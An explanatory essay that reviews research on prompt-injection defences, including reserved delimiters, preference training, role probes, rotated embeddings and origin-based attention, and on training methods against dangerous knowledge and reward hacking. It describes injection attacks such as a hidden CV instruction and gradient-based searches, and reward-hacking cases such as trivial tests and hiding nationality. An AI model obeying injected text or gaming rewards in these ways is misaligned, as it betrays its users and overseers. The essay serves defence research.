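In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a sceptical assessment of this work. One of its technical directors, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that the comparison between the two flaws is dangerous because it makes prompt injection look fixable. Suppose a recruitment tool instructs a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and an applicant hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it. In SQL, instructions and data differ in kind: an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. A language model does only one thing, which is to estimate

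P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

The first 40 tokens of a prompt might be a developer's instruction and the rest a job applicant's CV, but the model puts them all through the same calculation. It never classifies a token as a command, so engineers have no step at which to block commands from the wrong source. David C describes filters, training and special markers as ways to "overlay" the distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it, and thinks prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as parameterized queries are for SQL injection.

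The post recommends thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program that mistakenly uses its authority to carry out a request from someone who has less. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". The post advises limiting what the model can do, and not using one where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

This accurately describes standard language models, but it doesn't prove that separation is impossible. A model receives one undifferentiated sequence because its designers chose that format. They could add a second input that records who supplied each token, as some of the methods below do. Making the model act on that record for every input is harder.

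### Delimiters that an attacker cannot forge

The simplest way to mark data is to put it between delimiters, such as a line of dashes above and below the CV. But the applicant can type dashes too, just as a visitor to the login page can type a quote mark. StruQ (2025), by Sizhe Chen, David Wagner and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, uses reserved tokens as delimiters that the applicant can't forge. A language model receives text as a list of numbers, one per token, and StruQ sets aside a few numbers used only to mark the parts of a prompt. Before the prompt reaches the model, a program inserts these tokens and removes any text from the CV that would produce one, so every reserved token the model receives comes from the program.

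Filtering reserved tokens out of the data eliminates a small vulnerability class. The event it rules out, a reserved token that comes from the data, can be defined exactly without describing any attack. Ordinary code prevents this event for every input, and the guarantee depends only on the filter and the code that assembles the prompt.

Preventing untrusted text from escaping its delimiters eliminates a class of attacks, but that class accounts for little of the harm. A database's parser must treat quoted text as data, whereas a language model has no parser to enforce its delimiters. The model processes them as more tokens in the sequence and can still obey an ordinary sentence placed between them.

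StruQ relies on training to prevent that. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which takes a model that has only learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on clean examples, where it should follow the instruction, and on examples with an additional instruction in the data, which it should ignore. Known hand-written attacks then succeeded close to 0% of the time, but GCG, an automated search that uses the model's gradient to choose tokens, succeeded about 60% of the time.

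Training is also the only protection against tokens that merely resemble the reserved ones, since a filter for exact matches lets them through. In later tests by Berkeley researchers, attacks using these lookalikes succeeded 99.0% of the time against a model without special training.

### Preference training and its re-test

SecAlign, a 2025 successor to StruQ from an overlapping group of researchers, keeps the reserved tokens and the filter but changes the training. For each prompt that contains an injected instruction, the training data includes two replies. One, y⁺, does what the user asked, and the other, y⁻, does what the injected text asked. Training then reduces

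loss = −log σ(β·Δ), where Δ = log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to a reply, π₀ is that probability before this training began, β is a positive constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, Δ is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39.

The loss falls as Δ grows, so each step pushes the two replies further apart. It never reaches zero, because that would require an infinite Δ, and a standard language model gives every possible reply a positive probability. The loss also covers only the prompts in the training set. Both facts leave room for an attacker, but neither shows how much.

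SecAlign reduced the success rate of GCG to almost 0%, an apparent large improvement on StruQ. Pandya and colleagues then attacked the same models with a search that used the models' internal structure. It succeeded on 75% of the test cases against a Mistral model with SecAlign training and on 57% against a Llama 3 model, so the earlier result was due more to the limits of GCG than to the robustness of SecAlign.

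Pandya and colleagues assume an unusually strong attacker, with full access to the model's weights and knowledge of the whole prompt. They admit that this is often unrealistic, but SecAlign's designers tested it under the same assumptions. The attacker could add 25 tokens, compared with 20 in those tests, and success rates generally rose as the allowance increased to 35. Changes to an image are limited because a person will eventually notice them, but text in a web page has no comparable limit, since few people read every line of a page that their agent visits.

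### Feedback on each token

The Berkeley group later produced Meta SecAlign (2025), which puts untrusted data in a separate type of message and uses the same kind of preference training. Nasr and colleagues defeated it with adaptive attacks. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), which Chen and Wagner also co-wrote, reports that their own earlier method barely helps against a strong attacker.

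Some researchers attribute models' failure to separate instructions from data to the way preference training gives feedback. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of biodiversity based on a passage, and the passage contains a request to add a sentence about the seasons. The model explains biodiversity correctly and then adds the sentence. Preference training treats each reply as a whole, so this mixed reply is neither a good preferred example (y⁺) nor a good rejected one (y⁻).

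SecOPD gives feedback on every token. It uses two copies of the model, a student that trains and a teacher that stays fixed. The student answers the prompt that contains the injection. The teacher receives the same prompt without the injection, which is possible because the researchers inserted it themselves, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's reply. The feedback on the token zₜ is

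Aₜ = log P_teacher(zₜ | clean prompt, reply so far) − log P_student(zₜ | attacked prompt, reply so far)

In an invented example, the student gives the word "ecosystem" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.6. The feedback is log(0.6/0.5), or +0.18, which slightly encourages the word. After the explanation ends, the student begins a sentence with "The season", giving "season" a probability of 0.9. The teacher, whose input so far doesn't mention seasons, gives it 0.001, so the feedback is −6.8, which strongly discourages the word. The teacher's input also includes the reply so far, so after "The season after autumn is", it too gives "winter" a high probability. The penalty therefore falls mostly on the words where the reply departs from the user's task.

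Peng and colleagues trained a 27-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 in several ways and attacked each resulting model. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on SEP, a text benchmark, and on AgentDojo, which tests agents that use tools, followed by the average score on seven tests of ordinary ability.

| Training | Fixed attacks, text | Adaptive attacks, text | Fixed attacks, agent | Ordinary ability |
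|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 88.1% |
| Meta SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 88.5% |
| One reward per reply (GRPO) | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 88.1% |

To generate the adaptive attacks, the researchers trained a language model separately against each defence and scored it on up to ten attempts per case. SecOPD reduced the attacker's success from 94% to 9% without a loss of average ability. This is the best result in this line of work, and it weakens the view that training cannot do much about prompt injection. The training also had some odd side effects. Peng and colleagues examined 46 mathematics problems that the original model had solved and the SecOPD model had not. Only four failures came from bad mathematics. In 20 cases the model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer, and in ten it stopped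 early.

A determined attacker would probably succeed more than 9% of the time. An attack counted only if two judge models, asked three times each, agreed every time, so the test probably missed some successes. The 4.7% for agents comes from a fixed attack. Meta SecAlign also looked strong in an easier adaptive test, where attacks with lookalike delimiters succeeded 5.5% of the time, but the trained attacker succeeded against it 94% of the time. Peng and colleagues expect that better attacks may break their model too, and "do not claim to solve prompt injection".

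### How models judge who is speaking

All these methods teach a model to treat text differently according to its tag, which marks whether the text comes from the developer, the user or a tool such as a web browser. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigates what the tags do inside a model. A model that resists an injected command may recognize that the command came from a web page, which would work however the attacker phrased it. It may instead resist because the command resembles attacks from its training, in which case an unfamiliar attack would succeed. Researchers can't tell which from the model's replies alone.

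Ye and colleagues therefore built role probes, which are simple classifiers that read the network's internal numbers, called activations, and predict which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on passages of ordinary web text, wrapping each passage in every tag in turn. Because the words were identical under all the tags, a probe could only learn the effect of the tag on the activations. In ordinary conversations, text with a user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could have learned to detect either the tag or the style. For any token, the probe gives the probability that the model is representing it as user text, tool text and so on.

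The probes worked on real conversations, which were not in their training data. But when Ye and colleagues removed all the tags from a conversation about gardening, the probes still identified the model's own reasoning with an average probability of 83%, compared with 85% before. The style of writing affected the model's activations in almost the same way as the tags did.

They then took text that users had written in 200 conversations and tagged it as tool output, which is how a prompt injection reaches an agent. In four models with 20 to 120 billion weights, the probes gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output. If the tag alone determined the classification, the probes should have classified almost none of it as user text.

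This misreading also predicts whether an attack works. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the command stayed the same while the text around it varied. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probes rated the command least like user text and 70% when they rated it most like user text. The relationship remained after Ye and colleagues controlled for the source claimed in the surrounding text. This is fairly strong evidence that models infer authority partly from how a passage sounds, although the surrounding text could also have influenced the agent in ways the probes don't measure.

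The same problem affects developers' instructions. The later text appeared in a system prompt, the less strongly the probes classified it as system text, and inserting more system tags made no difference. This may explain the known tendency of models to follow long system prompts less reliably.

The four models had no StruQ or SecAlign training, and a method such as SecOPD may give the tag more influence. Ye and colleagues suggest testing this with their probes. For ordinary models, their results give some support to David C's description of tags as an overlay.

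### Rotating the vectors of data

If a tag at the start of a passage is easy to override, one remedy is to mark every token. A model first looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of several thousand numbers. In a standard model, the word "delete" has the same embedding in a user's request as in a web page, so the model has to work out from context whether it is an instruction or data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives data tokens different embeddings by rotating them 90 degrees.

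The rotation splits an embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). If an embedding had only two numbers, say (3, 1), the word would keep that embedding in an instruction and would have this one in data:

```
| 0  -1 |   | 3 |   | -1 |
| 1   0 | × | 1 | = |  3 |
```

The new vector is as long as the old one and at right angles to it, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. This is true of any pair (a, b), since −ab + ba = 0, and therefore of the full embedding. The rotation also preserves the relationships among data words. If another word has the embedding (2, 4), its similarity to (3, 1), measured by the dot product, is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. After rotation the vectors are (−1, 3) and (−4, 2), and the dot product is still 4 + 6 = 10. Much of what the model learned about how words relate therefore still applies.

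The program that calls the model decides which tokens to rotate, so nothing in a web page can switch the rotation off. Engineers can add the rotation to an existing model, but must then fine-tune the model to use it. Zverev and colleagues did so with about 52,000 ordinary instructions and no examples of attacks, so that any gain in security would come from the rotation.

The separation test puts an unrelated request in either the instruction or the data. A model scores well if it carries out the request in the instruction and ignores the one in the data. The rotation raised the score by between 12.3 points (for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights) and 44.1 points (for Mistral), compared with models that had the same fine-tuning and ordinary delimiters. The models' ordinary abilities changed little.

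The gains against prompt injection were uneven. The table gives average success rates across six models.

| Benchmark | Delimiters only | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, attacks in text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, attacks in code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar type | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar type | 45% | 36% |

Individual models varied even more. On the unfamiliar StruQ attacks, the attack success rate dropped from 24.3% to 10.8% for Mistral but rose from 45.3% to 50.2% for the smaller Llama 2. These are fixed sets of attacks on single exchanges, so an attacker who adapts to the rotation would probably succeed more often.

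Zverev and colleagues also found that, in Llama 3.1 with rotated data embeddings, a probe could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy in the embeddings and stayed more accurate in later layers than with any of the alternatives. For an earlier method, which adds a learned vector to each data embedding instead of rotating it, the probe's accuracy also began at 100% but dropped to roughly the level of an ordinary model, which may be why that method did little against injections. When the researchers gave injected requests the unrotated embeddings of instructions and changed nothing else, the requests succeeded almost twice as often, so the rotation itself causes some of the resistance.

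The model therefore has nearly perfect information about which tokens are data, but it still follows some instructions in the data. Zverev and colleagues found an internal signal that normally accompanies instructions. In a standard model, it was active on 39% of the tokens in injected requests. The rotation reduced this to 15%.

### Attention that depends on a token's origin

The mark can also control how much information the model takes from each token. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) does this in the attention layers, where each token's vector gathers information from earlier tokens. It labels every token by origin: 0 for the developer, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other trusted material, and 3 for untrusted sources. The program assigns the labels, so an attacker can't change them. Each label also adds a learned vector to the token's embedding.

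In a standard transformer, token i gives token j a score that depends only on their vectors. Zhang and colleagues add a number that depends on their labels:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors that the network computes from the two tokens, d is their length, rᵢ and rⱼ are the origin labels, and B is a table of 16 numbers. Before the main security training, the entries of B are a large negative number, −δ, where the model's own output or the user's text attends to untrusted text, and zero everywhere else. Training then adjusts them. To turn scores into shares of attention, the layer raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

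Suppose a word of the reply can attend to only two earlier tokens, one from the user and one from a web page, and their scores are equal. Each token normally gets half the attention. If B lowers the score of the web page's token by 10, its share falls to e⁻¹⁰/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.005%.

Zhang and colleagues overstate this by calling it an architectural guarantee. A token can recover its share if its vectors produce a score 10 higher, and whether an attacker can achieve that depends on the weights. It might be possible to calculate the highest score a given network can produce and choose δ to exceed it by a wide margin, which would give a certificate. Zhang and colleagues don't do this or publish the value of δ.

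The paper's own adaptive tests on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights assumed an attacker with full access. GCG succeeded 50.71% of the time without a defence and 1.44% with it. Another automated attack's success rate fell from 48.44% to 1.56% according to the results table, although the text gives slightly different figures. Against a copy of the model trained on the same data without the architectural change, the two attacks succeeded 3.19% and 19.69% of the time, so the new architecture helped, mostly against the second attack.

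These tests are weaker evidence than they seem. GCG also succeeded almost 0% of the time against SecAlign, but Pandya and colleagues succeeded more often with a different search. Reducing attention to untrusted tokens shrinks their effect on the output, which also shrinks the gradient that GCG follows. Athalye and colleagues found the same weakness in several image defences. All of Zhang and colleagues' figures come from their own tests, and outsiders have had little time to attack the method since the paper appeared in September 2026.

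A more basic problem is that the defence works by preventing the model from reading untrusted text. When Zhang and colleagues set the table B to zero in the finished model, attacks on their main benchmark succeeded 72% of the time, against 32.5% for the original model and 0.7% with B in place. The model had evidently not learned to read untrusted text without obeying it. If δ were infinite, no injection in text labelled 3 could work, but the model also could not summarize a web page with that label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses useful material labelled 3 as well, and suggest finer labels.

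In each training example with an attack, Zhang and colleagues label the document as trusted and only the injected sentence as untrusted. A real program can identify a document as coming from the web, but it can't identify which sentence an attacker planted. If it could, it could delete the sentence. The low rate on the benchmark built this way therefore mostly measures how well the model disregards text that somebody has already identified as hostile. To check that the model was still useful, Zhang and colleagues compared its answers to 805 general requests with those of the original model and found little difference for Llama 3, but this doesn't test whether the model can work with untrusted documents.

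### Marking text and ignoring it

Code outside the network can guarantee that text carries the right mark. StruQ's filter, ASIDE's rotation and the origin labels all provide this guarantee, because the program sets the mark and the attacker controls only the words. The guarantee holds for every input, and the code it depends on is small enough to inspect. It can still fail if the program loses track of where a text came from. For example, if an agent copies a sentence from a web page into its own notes, Zhang and colleagues' labelling would treat the copy as the model's own words.

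There is no comparable guarantee that the model will ignore commands in marked text. The reply is a function f(x, r) of the tokens x and the marks r, and the weights determine what f does with r. As with safety fine-tuning, good results on the training examples don't show what f does for every x. David C mentions a hardware counterpart, a feature of ARM processors that tags memory with its purpose. The processor also enforces the separation between purposes, without which the tags would achieve little. A transformer processes the user's request and the web page with the same weights, and it has no mechanism that stops it from following commands in text with the wrong mark.

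Better training can still reduce the number of successful attacks. SecOPD, for example, cut the success rate from 94% to 9%. Preventing all of them would require replacing the learned behaviour with a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues' method comes closest to this, but it also shows the drawback, since the simplest fixed rule is that the model doesn't read the data. Systems such as Google's CaMeL put the rule in the software around the model, which remains unreliable.

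### Data that should change the answer

Such a rule is hard to write partly because data is supposed to influence the reply. In a parameterized query, the visitor's name determines which row the database returns, but only through the comparison that the developer wrote, `name = $1`, so the developer knows in advance what kind of influence the value can have. A CV should also influence a model's score, but nobody can list all the legitimate ways. For example, a statement that the applicant has ten years of experience should raise the score, but an order to approve the application should not.

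Zhang and colleagues try to formalize this separation as a requirement that untrusted tokens may influence the output, but not as instructions. Their formula leaves "instruction" undefined, whereas Su and Wassermann could define an SQL injection exactly, from the parse tree. English has no grammar that allows such a definition. If an email contains "Please reply by Friday," an assistant summarizing it has to report that instruction without obeying it. But when the user asks the assistant to deal with whatever the email requests, it has to act on the same sentence.

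Text can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) added arguments for the wrong verdict to emails, comments and film reviews, without asking the model to do anything else, and counted how many of its correct verdicts changed.

| Task | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | 47.3% | 15.2% |
| Detecting negative reviews | 56.1% | 22.8% |
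| Detecting spam | 58.9% | 55.3% |

Most of the ordinary injections that Liu and colleagues tried against these defences succeeded less than 20% of the time. In a separate test, a misled model without either defence kept doing its assigned task, but with bad information. In three of four variants, it still followed its developer's additional instructions, such as using a particular output format, 98% of the time.

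StruQ and SecAlign were not designed to protect a model's judgements from false claims in its data, and the experiments cover only tasks with two possible verdicts. But the results show that perfect separation of instructions from data would not make those judgements trustworthy. A spam filter has to consider what an email says, and an email can make false claims about what counts as spam. To reject those claims, the model needs to know about spam, and marking where the text came from doesn't give it that knowledge.

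## Training that removes knowledge or incentives

Most of the training methods described so far make bad behaviour rarer but leave the model able to produce it. According to a theorem by Wolf and colleagues, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has only weakened. Some researchers instead try to remove the knowledge or incentives the behaviour depends on. A model that never learned how to make a weapon can reveal little about it even when a jailbreak succeeds, and training that never rewards long-term schemes gives the model no incentive to learn them.

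### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model matters most when its weights are open, because anyone can download the model, run it without filters and fine-tune it. A few hundred training steps are usually enough to undo existing safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would resist such fine-tuning for longer if it had never been trained on the dangerous material. The study focused on biology related to biological weapons and used published research as a fairly harmless stand-in.

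Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents pass at this stage.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those it judges to be about the unwanted topic.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, 8.4% of those in the main training phase. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without.

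They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biological threats. Choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of these questions right, so they also used a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. But all the models were weak for their size, so the tests may have missed a loss that would appear in more capable models.

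The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards was Circuit Breakers, which also failed against Nasr and colleagues' jailbreaks. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with no biology in it undid Circuit Breakers but didn't change the filtered models' knowledge.

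The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Their attack used the same collection that supplied the blocklist, so the filter was well matched to the test, whereas a real developer has to guess which material an attacker will use.

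### What filtering leaves

A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. Circuit Breakers made models fail even when the prompt contained the answer, so the two defences complement each other, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with the summaries. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for a paper could simply read it, so the model adds little. That argument is weaker for a model that can combine many papers into a plan.

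The filter also misses some documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier finds 98% of the relevant documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant. At those rates, it would miss 20,000 of a million relevant documents, and more than half of the documents it removed would be harmless.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens from the training data, instead of whole documents, gives a better trade-off between removing unwanted abilities and keeping useful ones. It also reports that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but warns that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses.

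Filtering may only delay an attacker. *DETER* (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge by filtering and by suppression, an additional training signal that pushes the model away from predicting medical text. With enough fine-tuning, every model in the comparison predicted medical papers as well as one trained without any filter.

Filtering also comes with no proof of what a model can infer from the remaining text. Private training provably limits the influence of any one record, whereas filtering removes thousands of related documents at once, and researchers must run experiments to find out what the model still knows. The facts to exclude are at least easier to describe than "harmful answers", though a trained classifier has to decide which documents to remove.

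Many kinds of misbehaviour don't depend on particular facts or documents. When other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones given the same safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests.

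### Confining a topic to weights that can be deleted

Suppose a developer wants one version of a model that knows virology, for a hospital, and another that doesn't, for everyone else. Filtering the training data would require training two models. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a way to train a single model and control where it stores what it learns. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. With gradient routing, virology texts mainly change a reserved group of weights, which the developer deletes afterwards to make the version without virology.

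This can work better than filtering when the developer has labelled only some of the relevant texts. Suppose a simplified model predicts virology well when a + b = 1, where b is in the reserved weights, a is in the rest, and both start at 0. Labelled virology texts can change only b, and they raise it to 0.9. Unlabelled virology texts can change both numbers, but only 0.1 is left to learn, so a rises to about 0.05. Deleting b then leaves about 0.05. If the developer had filtered out the labelled texts instead, the model would have learned the full amount from the unlabelled ones. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

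They found signs of it in a small model trained on children's stories, from which they tried to remove the ability to write about forests and trees. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, though it made the model worse at other stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining on 64 forest stories.

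They also tried it on a language model with 700 million weights, routing only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the reserved weights at first damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text as much as those of virology, so they repaired it with 32 steps of ordinary training. They then retrained it on two virology texts, after which its error on virology was still 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. This shows that deleting the weights removed some knowledge, but retraining on two texts is a very weak attack.

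Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, in which labelled texts on the unwanted topic change only the reserved weights. They switch those weights off while the model trains on text known to be harmless, so it learns to work without them. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The table shows how much biology text an attacker had to fine-tune on before the model predicted biology text as well as one trained normally.

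| Method | Tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Deleting reserved weights | 92 million |

The method needed 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. In separate tests on even smaller models, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the other weights as model size increased.

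Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled up the idea of serving different versions from one model. They add a small module for each sensitive topic to every layer, so that a layer computes

output = E₀(h) + m₁·E₁(h) + m₂·E₂(h) + …

Here h is the layer's input, E₀ is the main block and the other blocks are the modules. Each m is 1 if the user may have that capability and 0 if not. One model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language replaced five separately filtered models and needed a fifth as much training. In models with up to 5 billion weights, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering, and the removed ability fell further behind as the models grew.

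Ordinary code sets each m, so the module is certain to be off, but some of the knowledge may also be in the main weights. In the experiments on real topics, half of the sensitive batches also updated those weights, because the model otherwise learned the topic less well. Roland and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens could recover the ability, far fewer than the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attacker to recover part of it.

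The tests on children's stories also show how much a model can do on a topic it has never seen. A model's score is the fraction of a full training run that an ordinary model needs to match it. On stories about deadlines, a model that had never seen one scored 0.65, and the model with its deadline module removed scored 0.61. Stories about deadlines are mostly like other stories, and much of virology is probably like the rest of biology.

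### Rewarding each step without the future

Deleting knowledge doesn't stop a model from using ordinary skills to do something its developers didn't want. Such behaviour often comes from reinforcement learning, which gives a model's actions numerical rewards and adjusts the weights towards whatever earned more. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Developers usually respond by changing the reward once they notice the trick, a point fix that leaves unnoticed tricks in place.

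Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, try to remove the incentive for any trick that needs more than one step. At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of present and expected future rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", favours the action with the highest

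rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer finds sensible.

Take a model that writes tests for a program in the first step and the program itself in the second. The overseer rewards the tests for being correct, and the program earns a reward for passing them. With these invented numbers, trivial tests pay off in the second step:

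| First step | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Trivial tests get a higher reward than thorough ones in ordinary training (1.8 versus 1.5) but a lower one under MONA (0.8 versus 0.9), so ordinary training teaches the model to write trivial tests and MONA teaches it to write thorough ones. The overseer doesn't have to realize that trivial tests are a way to cheat, but does have to score them lower. If the overseer gave both kinds 0.9, MONA would favor neither, and the model would keep whatever habit it started with.

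Farquhar and colleagues prove the general version. An agent choosing an action under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, but MONA limits its incentives to the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

### Three tests of MONA

The first test used the task in the example. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, to write tests and then code. Ordinary training led to simple tests and high rewards, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA led to lower rewards but better programs.

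In the second, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while another model checked for any mention of it, and then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but expressed doubts about the spare income of an English teacher with identical finances. With MONA, it reached about the highest score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its decisions.

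The third test was a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees one box go in. An agent that can plan far enough ahead blocks the camera with a box and then scores twice, but the MONA agent did not do this. Agents that took more future steps into account did better at the task when the overseer's approval was inaccurate, but they were also more likely to block the camera.

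Both methods received the same rewards in each comparison, which is good evidence that the difference came from how training used those rewards. But Farquhar and colleagues built all three environments around a known multi-step trick, and the two with language models lasted only two steps.

### What MONA leaves

MONA doesn't stop tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes the expected test inputs and returns the right answers without solving the problem. A chatbot flattering a user is another one-step trick. Farquhar and colleagues hope that such tricks are easier to catch, but catching them requires designers to make each step small enough to judge.

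If the overseer approves a bad plan, the model learns it, and the model has an incentive to make its actions look better than they are. The overseer must also judge each action without seeing its outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the result a frozen copy of the model got from the rewritten loan application, the model started hiding nationality in the text again.

Some excellent plans also look bad to the overseer. When the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, expert players first thought its move 37 in the second game was a blunder. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they expect the loss of performance to outweigh the risks.

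MONA's theorem is about incentives during training. It doesn't guarantee anything about behaviour, because a model may already have learned to scheme from its training text or may generalize in an unexpected way. Unlike a type checker, which rejects a bad program, MONA only stops rewarding bad behaviour.

### Any proxy reward can be hacked

If designers could write a reward that agreed closely enough with what they want, they wouldn't need to limit how far ahead training looks. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that this is harder than it sounds. They compare a true reward, which measures what people want, with a proxy, the reward that training uses. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which

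J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

where J is the average total reward that a policy earns. In other words, some change of behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. Its owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. Any plan that scores higher on the proxy includes at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, so skipping the kitchen can at worst cancel the gain.

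The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 1 true point and 0 proxy points. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 of each on average. The second robot scores higher on the proxy, although it does half as much work.

Skalse and colleagues prove this for any environment with finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. If the available policies include some policy and every small variation on it, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) meets this condition.

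This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum, in which each action in each state contributes its reward multiplied by how often the policy takes it. So if every small shift in behaviour is allowed and two reward functions rank even one pair of policies differently, some allowed shift raises one sum and lowers the other.

The theorem also covers restricted sets of good policies, such as all policies within a fixed distance of the best, and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. For a finite list of policies, however, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward and doesn't value them all equally, if the policies' visit counts don't all lie on a single line. Visit counts record how often each policy takes each action in each state, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the condition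 to this form. The proof changes the true reward gradually until two policies tie, so the proxy it finds may be almost as hard to write down as the true reward.

A language model's policy can vary continuously with its weights, so limiting it to a finite list of policies is a severe restriction. The model would lose much of the same flexibility as the chatbot that can only choose among approved replies. MONA's combination of reward and approval is also a proxy, so it is hackable in this sense, although training no longer searches for multi-step hacks.

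The theorem shows that a hack exists but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, since it counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence against the proxy. For example, a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this needn't be a concern because a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to do that. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and looks for a weaker one. The strict definition is still the relevant one for eliminating a vulnerability class, because any weaker guarantee depends on how training goes.

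### An AI without goals

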